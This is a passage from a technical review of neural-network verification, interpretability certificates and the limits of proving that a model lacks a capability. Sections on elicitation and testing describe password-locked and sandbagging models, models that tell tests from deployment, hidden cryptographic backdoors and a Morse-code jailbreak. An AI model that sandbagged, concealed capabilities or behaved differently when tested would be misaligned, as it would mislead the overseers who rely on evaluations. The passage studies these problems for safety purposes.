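To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to use the learned algorithm. Their next proofs consider only two numbers at a time, such as the largest and the last, and treat many values of the remaining numbers together. This works because attention falls quickly as numbers get smaller, so that a number four below the largest gets only about 1/140 of the largest number's weight. Even the most harmful such number typically shifts the logits by about 0.3, while the largest number usually favours the correct answer by at least 7. The proofs can therefore assume the most harmful case and still succeed. They do not certify inputs where another number is too close to the largest.

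Handling two variables at a time can introduce an error like the one in interval propagation. Suppose we want to minimize f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f = y, g = −y and y is between 0 and 63. The sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −63 because f is smallest at y = 0 and g at y = 63. Moving the part of g that depends mainly on y into f removes this error. In the models' proofs, this change alone raised the certified accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

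| What the proof checks | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with approximate attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Pairs, with a faster bound on the approximation error | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last two proofs save nothing noticeable at this size, but their attention calculations grow more slowly as the range of numbers increases.

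The approximate scores are based on the assumption that attention depends only on the size of each number. This assumption fits some of the 151 models better than others, and the same type of proof tends to certify higher accuracy where the fit is better. In one group of proofs, how well the assumption fits explains about 41 per cent of the variance in the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations found by any method, and cites later work that uses such proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Such comparisons make sense only between proofs of similar length. Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding give worse bounds, because they also discard more detail to save computation.

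### How small errors compound

The attention scores depend on a product of four matrices. The explanation accounts for the main pattern in each matrix and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless. But computing this bound requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid.

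The table shows how the bound on this error depends on how much of the product the proof computes. The last column divides the bound by 7 to express it in steps between neighbouring numbers.

| Method | Bound on the error | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the full product and inspect it | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Compute part of the product and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | 43 | 6 |
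| Combine row differences without computing any product | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the root sums of squared entries | 2,732 | 390 |

No two numbers in the input differ by more than 63, so the last bound is vacuous. Multiplying singular values is sound, but it allows for each matrix stretching most strongly in exactly the same direction as the previous one. The actual remainders don't line up like this. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders' entries with random draws from the same distribution, the error was typically about 1.31.

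As with Gaussian measurement matrices, the proof has to rule out an unlikely bad case for the model's particular matrices. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound, and suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical errors.

Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose an explanation of a 12-layer network describes each layer to within δ = 0.01, and each layer can multiply an existing error by at most K. The error after layer l is then at most K times the error after layer l − 1, plus δ. After 12 layers it is at most

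δ(1 + K + K² + … + K¹¹).

This is 0.12 for K = 1 and 0.21 for K = 1.1, but about 41 for K = 2. A transformer layer adds an update to its input. If the update can multiply an error by c, the general bound for the whole layer is K = 1 + c, so this kind of bound grows at every layer.

To stop the growth, the explanation must show that later layers remove the errors. Suppose the correct value of x is always 0 or 1, and each layer computes

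r(x) = ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2).

This function returns 0 whenever x is at most 1/4 and 1 whenever x is at least 3/4. Between those points it doubles differences, so K = 2 and the general bound after 12 layers is again about 41. But an error of 0.01 around 0 or 1 stays within the flat parts of the function, so the next layer removes it and adds at most 0.01 of its own. The error therefore never exceeds 0.01, whatever the depth. The proof works because the explanation identifies the invariant that values stay within 1/4 of 0 or 1 at every layer, even after the new error is added.

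### Certified circuits

Interpretability researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they believe produces it. They usually test a circuit by patching, which means replacing the activations of all other components with fixed values, such as zeros or averages. If the output hardly changes on a sample of inputs, they consider the circuit faithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to extend this test from a sample to a continuous region of inputs.

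Their method offers two guarantees about faithfulness. Input robustness means that, with the patched values fixed, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the network's output for every input in small regions around chosen examples. Patching robustness means that, with the input fixed, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every combination of patched values that the network could produce on a continuous region of inputs.

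Hadad and colleagues check either guarantee by joining the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both parts receive the same input. For patching robustness, the network receives a second input, and its activations supply the circuit's patched values. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to bound the difference between the two outputs.

The circuit should also be small. A greedy algorithm starts with the whole network, tries to remove one component at a time, and keeps each removal that passes the check. Repeating this until no single removal passes can take on the order of n² checks for n components. A binary search needs about log n checks, but it guarantees only that at least one component of the resulting circuit is essential.

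The circuit may not be the smallest even when every component is individually essential. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, the components compute bits, and the output is their exclusive or (XOR). If three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, the output is x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one component changes the answer, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct.

If adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, the circuit found by the greedy algorithm cannot contain a smaller faithful one. If it did, we could add all but one of the missing components to the smaller circuit and it would still be faithful, so the algorithm would have removed the remaining component. In practice, an incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a harmless removal. The algorithm then has to keep the component, so the certified circuit can be larger than necessary.

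Hadad and colleagues tested the method on vision models that are common in verification research. They reported much stronger robustness guarantees than standard circuit discovery provides, and found that even infinitesimal changes could break the faithfulness of circuits chosen by sampling.

A certified circuit can help prove claims about the network. If the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most δ over a region, and the circuit's output never exceeds t − δ there, then the network's output never exceeds t there. But certifying the δ bound requires bounding the whole network and the circuit together, so verifying the network directly may be easier for a single claim. The circuit is more likely to save work when people want to prove many claims about the same region.

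### The difference between a layer and its replacement

Researchers often explain a language model by studying a substitute for part of it. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activation. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, and approximates the MLP's output using sparse features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calls both interpretable replacement networks.

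An explanation of the replacement applies to the model only if the two compute nearly the same thing. Stable features do not guarantee this, because a replacement that always activated the same harmless features would give a stable explanation whatever the model did.

Ladner and Althoff therefore verify a difference network. For an activation h, it computes

D(h) = MLP(h) − T(h) for a transcoder T, or D(h) = h − SAE(h) for a sparse autoencoder.

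The quantity that is hard to compute is δ*, the largest absolute value of any entry of D(h) over a box of activations. An attack searches the box for a large disagreement, which gives a lower bound on δ*. The verifier computes a certified upper bound with a method similar to linear bound propagation. It subtracts one computation from the other and bounds the difference, because bounding them separately could use different values of h for each and would give a looser bound.

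Another shortcut avoids storing large sets of possible feature values. With it, the median calculation took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff used Lean to check that their additions to the verifier are sound.

In layer 1 of GPT-2, they certify that the autoencoder's disagreement is typically below 1, which is similar to how much the model's own activations change under the same perturbations. The disagreement grows in later layers. The attacks also find larger differences there, so loose verification cannot be the only reason for the growth.

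The gap between the two bounds can be wide. The next table gives median values for an autoencoder in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B.

| Change to the sentence | Largest difference found by attack | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words replaced by synonyms | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence rephrased by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

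This autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. For the rephrased sentences, the verifier cannot rule 131,037 of the features in or out of those 32, so it must allow for a vast number of combinations.

### Training the replacement to agree

Ladner and Althoff next retrained the GPT-2 layer-6 autoencoder with a loss that penalises the size of the certified set of differences. This made the upper bound about 90 per cent tighter. It also made the codes sparser, averaging 13.9 active features instead of 74.4.

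The improved bound is still large. Its median is about 50, which implies a starting value of roughly 500, while the input boxes have a median radius of only 0.69. The bound is for the worst of 768 entries, so most entries may agree much better, but the certificate does not prove that the replacement is a close match.

The benefit also depends on the size of the box. In a separate experiment, every box had the same radius, and the autoencoder was trained separately for each radius.

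| Radius of input box | Median bound, original | Median bound, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |

At the smallest radius, retraining made the bound almost three times looser. No certified bound can be smaller than the error at the centre of the box. Retraining probably increased that error while making the disagreement grow more slowly away from the centre. Ladner and Althoff attribute the result to the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

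### Which features provably remain

An auditor who reads a model's features also needs them to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Ladner and Althoff compare the 20 strongest features before and after an attack, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. For GPT-2's autoencoder, this overlap fell to 0.27 (about eight shared features out of 20) in the worst layer when the box came from single-synonym changes, and to 0.05 (about two) when it came from full rephrasings.

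To certify that a feature remains in the top 20, the verifier computes the range of every feature over the box. The feature is safe if fewer than 20 others have an upper limit at or above its lower limit. This test certifies only two or three of the original top 20, even after retraining.

The test can miss features that always remain. Suppose only the stronger of two features counts, and their strengths are h and h − 1, where h ranges from 2 to 5. The first is always stronger, but the test cannot certify it because the two ranges, [2, 5] and [1, 4], overlap. The test's failure to certify the other 17 or 18 features therefore does not show that they can disappear.

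Ladner and Althoff think much of the instability comes from the language model itself. Its next-token prediction changes for 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases, so a faithful replacement should sometimes change too. But the boxes may also contain activations that no sentence would produce, and these results don't separate the two causes.

In their safety example, the prompt is a question about how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder concern biology. The attack removes all four, which could mislead an auditor who relies on them. However, the attack searches a set of activations built from small wording changes, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", and the point it finds need not be the activation of any real sentence.

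### From separate layers to the whole model

For the main experiments, Ladner and Althoff collected 1,000 sentences and generated paraphrases of each. They ran the paraphrases through the model, recorded the activations at one chosen word in a given layer, and took the smallest box containing them. As in the safeNLP benchmark, an unsampled paraphrase may fall outside the box.

They also use the recorded activations to build each layer's box independently, so a proof about layer 6 does not establish that layers 1 to 5 send every allowed input into layer 6's box. The certificates cover individual layers around particular sentences, not the whole network or all inputs to the model.

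Ladner and Althoff propose connecting the layers by proving that every possible output of one block lies inside the input box of the next. The first box would have to contain all the allowed inputs. The same kind of invariant stopped the errors in the 12-layer example. The boxes are currently too small for this to work. In layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box is about a fifth of the size it needs to be.

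Enlarging a box can make the containment easier to prove, but it also loosens the certified difference inside that layer and may require larger boxes later. More computation could tighten the bounds. A developer could also retrain parts of the language model to keep each block's outputs within a smaller region, but would then have to check how much this reduced the model's performance.

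## Certifying that a capability is absent on every input

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They proposed listing every feature in the network. Researchers could then prove statements of the form "no feature in this network does this", and so show that certain types of circuit do not exist. The proof would cover a finite list of features instead of an astronomically large set of inputs.

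The simplest such statement, that the network has no feature for deception, would usually be false, because a useful model has to represent bad behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Choosing those circuits is hard, because a model that writes crime novels uses deception features to produce a swindler's dialogue. The claim therefore can't cover every circuit that produces text, and would have to distinguish a character's lies from the model's own.

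A proof of the subtler claim would need three parts, each of which has to hold on every input.

1. Every activation is a combination of listed features, plus a remainder too small to matter.
2. The features labelled as deception include every feature that carries this information.
3. The effect of those features on circuits X, Y and Z stays below a stated limit.

Current dictionaries fall well short of the first part. In the Pythia experiments by Nelson and colleagues, the remainder was about 0.4 times as long as the activation. A weighted sum in the next layer that aligned with the remainder could therefore pick up a signal 40 per cent as strong as the strongest the whole activation could produce. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem at a much larger scale. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions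 from a dictionary of 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

The list also depends on the text used to train the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts have one. A concept missing from the list may therefore still be present in the model. The third part is even harder, because dictionaries describe activations and not the weights that act on them.

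Sharkey and colleagues discuss this approach under the name "enumerative safety". Its strongest goal is to show that the model has no mechanism that would cause it to deliberately behave undesirably. They consider a weaker version more feasible in the near term. If researchers could identify all of a network's components and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably can't explain how to make one. Sharkey and colleagues think formal proofs of nontrivial properties of large, general systems are far beyond current interpretability, and cite Gross and colleagues' work on a one-layer transformer as a glimpse of what success might look like.

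Even the weaker version could miss a capability made of harmless parts. A model might combine general microbiology, standard laboratory technique and planning, without any component that a researcher would label "bioweapons". It may also combine them over hundreds of generated words, whereas Sharkey and colleagues note that most interpretability research studies the prediction of a single word.

### Writing down what must not happen

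A verifier needs a formal claim, such as "the score s(x) is at most t for every prompt x". The obvious formal claims don't work for capabilities. For example, the claim that a model never outputs a particular string is false for any model that can copy its prompt, because a user can type "Repeat the following text" followed by the string. The user learns nothing from that output because they supplied the string themselves.

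Excluding prompts that contain the string doesn't help much, because the user can write it backwards or in a simple code and ask the model to decode it. The problem persists even for a capability that is easy to define, such as factoring a certain 600-digit number whose factors nobody knows. Anyone could check an answer by multiplication. However, one of the possible prompts contains the two factors and asks the model to repeat them. Nobody could write that prompt on purpose, but it belongs to the input domain, so the claim "the model does not output the factors on any input" is false.

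An absence claim has to exclude prompts that already supply the answer, in plain or coded form. One way is to limit the length of the prompt, so that a long harmful answer must come mostly from the model. The claim then doesn't cover longer prompts, which real users often write. The claim also needs a definition that covers every harmful answer, including paraphrases, translations and versions with mistakes that a competent reader would correct.

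A second network could judge the model's answers. A verifier could then treat the model and the judge as one large network and try to prove that the judge's score never exceeds t. If the judge wrongly gives a score above t to even one meaningless output that the model can produce, no valid certificate exists. If the judge misses some harmful outputs, the certificate doesn't rule them out. Rare mistakes by the judge do little damage in an ordinary test, but they matter here because the proof has to hold for every input.

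Often the harm lies outside the text a model produces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators can't directly test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they may use a multiple-choice test about synthesising a pathogen. Even if a proof showed that the model always fails this test, the model might still help the amateur in some other way. Sharkey and colleagues add that a proof about a system that acts in the world needs a model of the environment, which may be impossible to formalise. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed specification becomes inadequate with time, because society's demands for safety change as AI systems become more capable.

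### A domain of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and many models accept far longer ones. A proof would not have to check each prompt separately. Bollig's proof that a small network computes the maximum covers infinitely many inputs in one line, and Gross and colleagues could treat many inputs together because the order of the numbers hardly mattered. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for language models, where a single word can reverse the meaning of everything after it.

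To cover all prompts at once, a verifier could let the vector at each position range over a region that contains the vectors of all 100,000 tokens. This is sound, but the region also contains mixtures that correspond to no token, such as the point halfway between "always" and "never". Nearly every unit that responds to the text becomes unstable, the attention weights can take almost any values, and the errors grow from layer to layer. The bound is then likely to be vacuous, with almost any next word still possible.

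A small experiment in *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how quickly bounds can loosen. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. Interval propagation certified boxes that covered up to 49 per cent of the square's area and was inconclusive on larger ones. For the whole square, it proved only that the output is at least 0.0002.

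The interval method causes much of this difficulty, and a better method could settle the claim exactly. Each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 32 + (32 × 31)/2 = 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so checking them all exactly takes a fraction of a second. The check might well find a violation, since the trained network reached only 95 per cent accuracy on a grid of test points. For networks with thousands of input dimensions and dozens of layers, this counting argument gives no manageable limit on the number of pieces.

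### Prompts, tools and further training

The same starting weights can give different results with a better prompt, a search tool, more time to reason or additional training. A certificate that a capability is absent must therefore bound the highest score that any allowed combination of these can reach, which is hard to compute exactly. A proof about the original weights does not cover a fine-tuned copy, because the copy computes a different function.

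The claim also has to limit the further training it allows. Without a limit, almost any claim of absence is false, because someone could train the model on the missing knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning improves a model's capabilities mainly by strengthening circuits it already has, and that fine-tuning can mask a capability in a way that simple changes reverse. A model's refusal to answer is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

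Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a capability that a model does not show by default. Researchers often practise it on models they have trained to hide something. A password-locked model, for example, performs well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. In a circuit-broken model, training disrupts the internal activations behind a capability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several elicitation methods on both kinds of model. The table gives the accuracy each method brought out in two models built on Mistral's base model.

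| Elicitation method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Writing the first words of the answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Learned changes to the attention heads | 52.3% | 57.1% |

Fine-tuning the password-locked model brought out half the accuracy that five worked examples did, but on the circuit-broken model fine-tuning worked better than the examples. The fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over five runs on the password-locked model.

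Judgements about elicitation methods can change within a year. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a benchmark, reported that activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, failed to bring out hidden capabilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that a different form of steering worked as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models. It only partly overturned the earlier finding for hidden coding ability, on three models specialised in code.

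Models that are not hiding capabilities also score higher when testers give them more resources. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger token budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, mathematics and other areas, and that tests at a fixed budget can understate newer models' capabilities by a growing margin. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of realistic security tasks, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a summary and feedback after a failed first attempt and then having it start afresh raised its success rate by 7.1 percentage points, to 41.2 per cent.

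*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that hidden capabilities could be harder to elicit from a model that underperforms because of its own goals, or because it has reasoned that it should, than from one deliberately locked with a password. Its experiments used only ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

### What a failed attempt proves

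Failing to elicit a capability does not put an upper limit on what a model can do, because a better prompt or tool may exist. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives an example of a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release.

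According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Righetti argues more optimistically that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe in that respect. The argument is strongest when the test is much easier than the harmful task. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide someone through making one. But the argument assumes that the model can't pass the test, which seeing it fail doesn't prove. The argument therefore can't certify that the capability is absent, though the probability it supports may be enough for many decisions.

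More testing, at any realistic scale, doesn't prove that a capability is absent on every input. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many labelled examples an examiner who sees only inputs and outputs needs to prove that a system computes an intended function. Their main proof uses circuits of threshold gates with n input bits, where each gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough.

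1. Choose t of the input bits. They can form 2ᵗ patterns, which divide the inputs into 2ᵗ separate blocks.
2. For any one pattern, add a gate that switches on only when the chosen bits match it. Connect this gate to the output with a weight large enough to override everything else. The altered circuit can now give a wrong answer in that block, and it is unchanged everywhere else.
3. Each test example lies in exactly one block, so it can expose at most one of the 2ᵗ altered circuits.
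4. With fewer than 2ᵗ examples, at least one altered circuit passes every test.

With t = n = 300, the examiner would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ examples, which is every possible input. The same construction works for an idealised transformer with one extra attention head in its last layer and six extra coordinates in its activations. The theorem is about proving that a system computes a particular function, but the count also applies to claims that a capability is absent. If the original circuit never outputs 1, each altered circuit can output 1 in its own block, and any smaller set of tests would miss at least one altered circuit.

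Tolerating some mistakes helps only if the tolerance is a fixed fraction of all inputs. A polynomial number of examples can then suffice, but the guarantee is very weak. For 300 input bits, an error rate of one in a million still allows the system to fail on 2 × 10⁸⁴ inputs, and a user looking for a failure needs to find only one of them.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for this problem in trained networks. For each of three number lengths, they trained 150 transformers to recognise correct sums of two binary numbers, and required each to pass two large sets of checks without a mistake. At a length of 10 bits, ten of the 150 made errors on a held-out set of examples, and no two of the ten failed on the same example. A tester drawing from that set at random would need 3,010,601 examples, or about 96 per cent of it, to have a 95 per cent chance of exposing all ten. The other 140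 models made no errors on the set, so training usually worked, but passing the checks did not distinguish these models from the ten that failed.

These results concern examiners who cannot look inside the system, whereas someone who read the altered circuit would find the extra gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open how much richer access would help, and whether ordinary training makes the most deceptive circuits unlikely.

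Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls certain training procedures can hide a behaviour so well that no efficient method, even one that reads the weights, can distinguish the network from a cleanly trained one. A sound certifier must refuse the network with the hidden behaviour. If it also runs in polynomial time, the distinguishing argument from sparse recovery implies that it must refuse almost every clean network from the same procedure. This applies only to procedures that allow such hiding. A developer might avoid the problem by choosing a different design, or by attaching a proof that draws on knowledge of the training run.

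### Agarwal's trilemma

In a preprint, Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once when the definition of alignment covers an open-ended set of inputs. Agarwal derives this from a computational barrier and a statistical one, and claims that each would remain if the other disappeared.

The computational barrier follows from known results, as Agarwal acknowledges. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time verifier can be both sound and complete unless P = NP. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of their input-output behaviour, by Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. For them, the result reduces to the general limit on verifying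 NP-hard quantities.

The statistical barrier is meant to show that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. A polynomial-time verifier can query the system on only finitely many inputs. Some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same answers on all of those inputs, so the verifier must reach the same verdict on both. A sound verifier must reject the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one.

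This argument assumes that the verdict depends only on the answers to the queries. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system as input, and under that definition the preprint's running example counts against the theorem. The example is a family of classifiers that output 1 when x > θ and 0 otherwise, for x between 0 and 1. A classifier is defined as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when 0.04 < x ≤ 0.06, so queries elsewhere cannot distinguish them. But a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05, a check that is sound and complete and takes one step.

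Even a verifier without access to θ could do very well here by querying the classifier at x = 0.05, where it outputs 1 exactly when θ < 0.05. Certifying whenever the output is 1 is sound and misses only θ = 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on the number of missed systems rules out this strategy by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems where the verifier has not queried, but a real verifier knows the specification before it chooses its queries.

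The claim that the barriers are independent fails for the same reason. Agarwal argues that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP. But if P = NP, a polynomial-time verifier that reads the weights could decide exactly whether a ReLU network's output exceeds a linear limit anywhere in a box of inputs, because that question is in NP.

The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, because the computational barrier is enough to prove it. The statistical argument is valid for outsiders who can only query a model, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give a precise version of it for specific classes of systems. Agarwal also sensibly recommends that a safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs it covers and what falls outside its coverage.

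Other impossibility arguments concern general procedures more than individual models. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) derives a similar trilemma from computability theorems. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself, but accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though possibly intractable, and that Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a system's internal description. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relies on the argument from finite observations but concedes that restricted systems or properties may be verifiable. A developer may therefore still be able to find a proof for one frozen model, especially if the model's design makes one easier to find.

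### Comparison with sparse recovery

Engineers could get useful certificates for sparse recovery, despite its worst-case hardness, because they could use coherence and convex optimisation on matrices that suited these methods. The table shows how many of these favourable conditions are missing when certifying that a capability is absent.

| | Sparse recovery | Absence of a capability |
|---|---|---|
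| Hard quantity | αₖ, the largest share of a null vector's mass on k entries | the highest score that any admissible prompt, tool or further training can reach |
| Domain | every k-sparse vector | at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, combined with every permitted tool and training run |
| Specification | one exact inequality, αₖ < 1/2 | no agreed formal definition for most dangerous capabilities |
| Freedom to design | engineers can often choose a matrix with low coherence | training sets the weights, and making them easier to verify tends to reduce performance |
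| Adversary | usually none, though a supplier could plant a flaw | users who search for weaknesses, and possibly a model that underperforms on purpose |

Sparse recovery is manageable, even though there are infinitely many k-sparse vectors, because a single matrix acts linearly on all of them, so a few facts about its columns limit every case. The main difference is that a language model applies a different linear function in each activation pattern, and its attention weights change with the prompt.

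The lack of a specification is a more basic obstacle. More computing power can tighten a bound on a defined quantity, but even a perfect verifier would need someone to define what counts as help with a bioweapon.

A typical-case guarantee also gives less protection when people search for the exceptions. If one prompt in a trillion elicits a dangerous capability, someone may find that prompt and publish it.

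Developers have the most influence over the design. They could train models whose layers keep activations within provable limits, or divide a system so that a small, verifiable part controls the dangerous actions. As with low-coherence matrices, the system might be less capable than an unrestricted one, and nobody has shown that these methods can produce a competitive language model.

### What developers can claim today

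Existing proofs cover every permitted state of a small controller, small boxes of inputs or activations, or the average accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial task. None shows that a general-purpose language model lacks a capability.

Some absence claims are easy to prove if ordinary software around the model enforces them. If a program deletes every copy of a forbidden string from the complete output, and repeats this until none remains, the whole system outputs that string on none of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts. The proof requires no information about the weights. A program that never passes on a request to transfer money can also guarantee that the model makes no transfers through it. These proofs cover only an action or an exact text, so the model could still describe the forbidden content in other words. Anyone who obtains the weights can also run them without the surrounding program.

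Developers base their claims about dangerous capabilities in frontier models on evaluations rather than certificates. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, the safety cases for these models increasingly depend on tests in which the model fails to do something dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a process in which a developer first decides what level of capability would allow severe harm, then chooses tests that should flag a model before it reaches that level. The pass condition includes a safety buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", a measure of progress in training. If the model stays below the pass condition, the developer concludes that it is at least one buffer away from the dangerous level.

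This reasoning depends on three empirical assumptions. The tests must measure something the harmful task requires. The developer's elicitation must come close to the best an attacker could achieve. And capabilities must not grow by more than the buffer before the next round of tests. Sharkey and colleagues note that developers can better support the second assumption by using their access to the weights, which ordinary users lack. If testers with this access fail to elicit a capability, users will probably find it even harder. The advantage disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

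*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative margin. It also asks companies to report results from before they add safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do. A margin is most convincing when the model scores far below the danger level even after strong elicitation and further effort no longer raises its score. It is less convincing when scores still rise with the testing budget, as McFadyen and colleagues found on several benchmarks. Some policy researchers want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, including an understanding of how a system reaches its conclusions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that two of them, Miotti and Wasil, acknowledge this is not yet possible in practice. It also cites the UK's AI Safety Institute as saying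 that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

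## Guarantees weaker than proof, from heuristic explanations to sampling

A sufficient certificate is sound but incomplete. For large language models, nobody has a certificate that succeeds often enough to be useful, so some researchers weaken soundness instead and accept a guarantee that is occasionally wrong. The simplest guarantee of this kind comes from random testing.

### What a clean test proves

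Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution, and a tester draws n inputs independently from it. The chance that the model fails on none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops below 5 per cent once pn exceeds ln 20, or about 3. If the tester sees no failures in n trials, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. The confidence level describes the test procedure. If p were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such tests would find no failures.

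Bounding the failure rate at one in a billion with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. At one second each, that is 95 years on one machine, or about three and a half days on 10,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent only raises the number of trials to 6.9 billion. At 95 per cent confidence, a single failure among n trials weakens the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then repairs the fault, the test has to start again with fresh inputs.

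None of these guarantees prevents a user from choosing an input that makes the network fail. A failure rate of one in a billion across the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens still leaves 10⁴⁹⁹¹ that do.

If the distribution of inputs changes between testing and use, the bound weakens, sometimes by a known factor. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate can grow at most r-fold, so with r = 1,000 the 3 billion trials guarantee only a failure rate of at most one in a million. If users send inputs that the test distribution never produces, there is no such r and no bound. A capable model may also tell tests from real use. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives this as a reason not to rely on running a system on huge numbers of inputs, since the traps that testers set may not work.

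### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can produce a guarantee against an adversary if the classifier can be changed. Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the standard bound for this method in 2019.

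Suppose f labels the noisy image "cat" with probability p above 1/2. Let p = Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the probability of "cat" falls most when the region f labels "cat" is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. It then falls to Φ(a − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r < σa. So g labels every image within a distance σa of x as a cat, regardless of f's internal structure.

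Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, but sampling can give a lower bound. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the label "cat", p is at least 0.9997 with 95 per cent confidence, which gives a = 3.43. With σ = 0.25, the certified distance is 0.86. In a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a change of that size could shift every value by almost four brightness levels out of 255. A hundred times as many samples would extend the distance only to 1.13.

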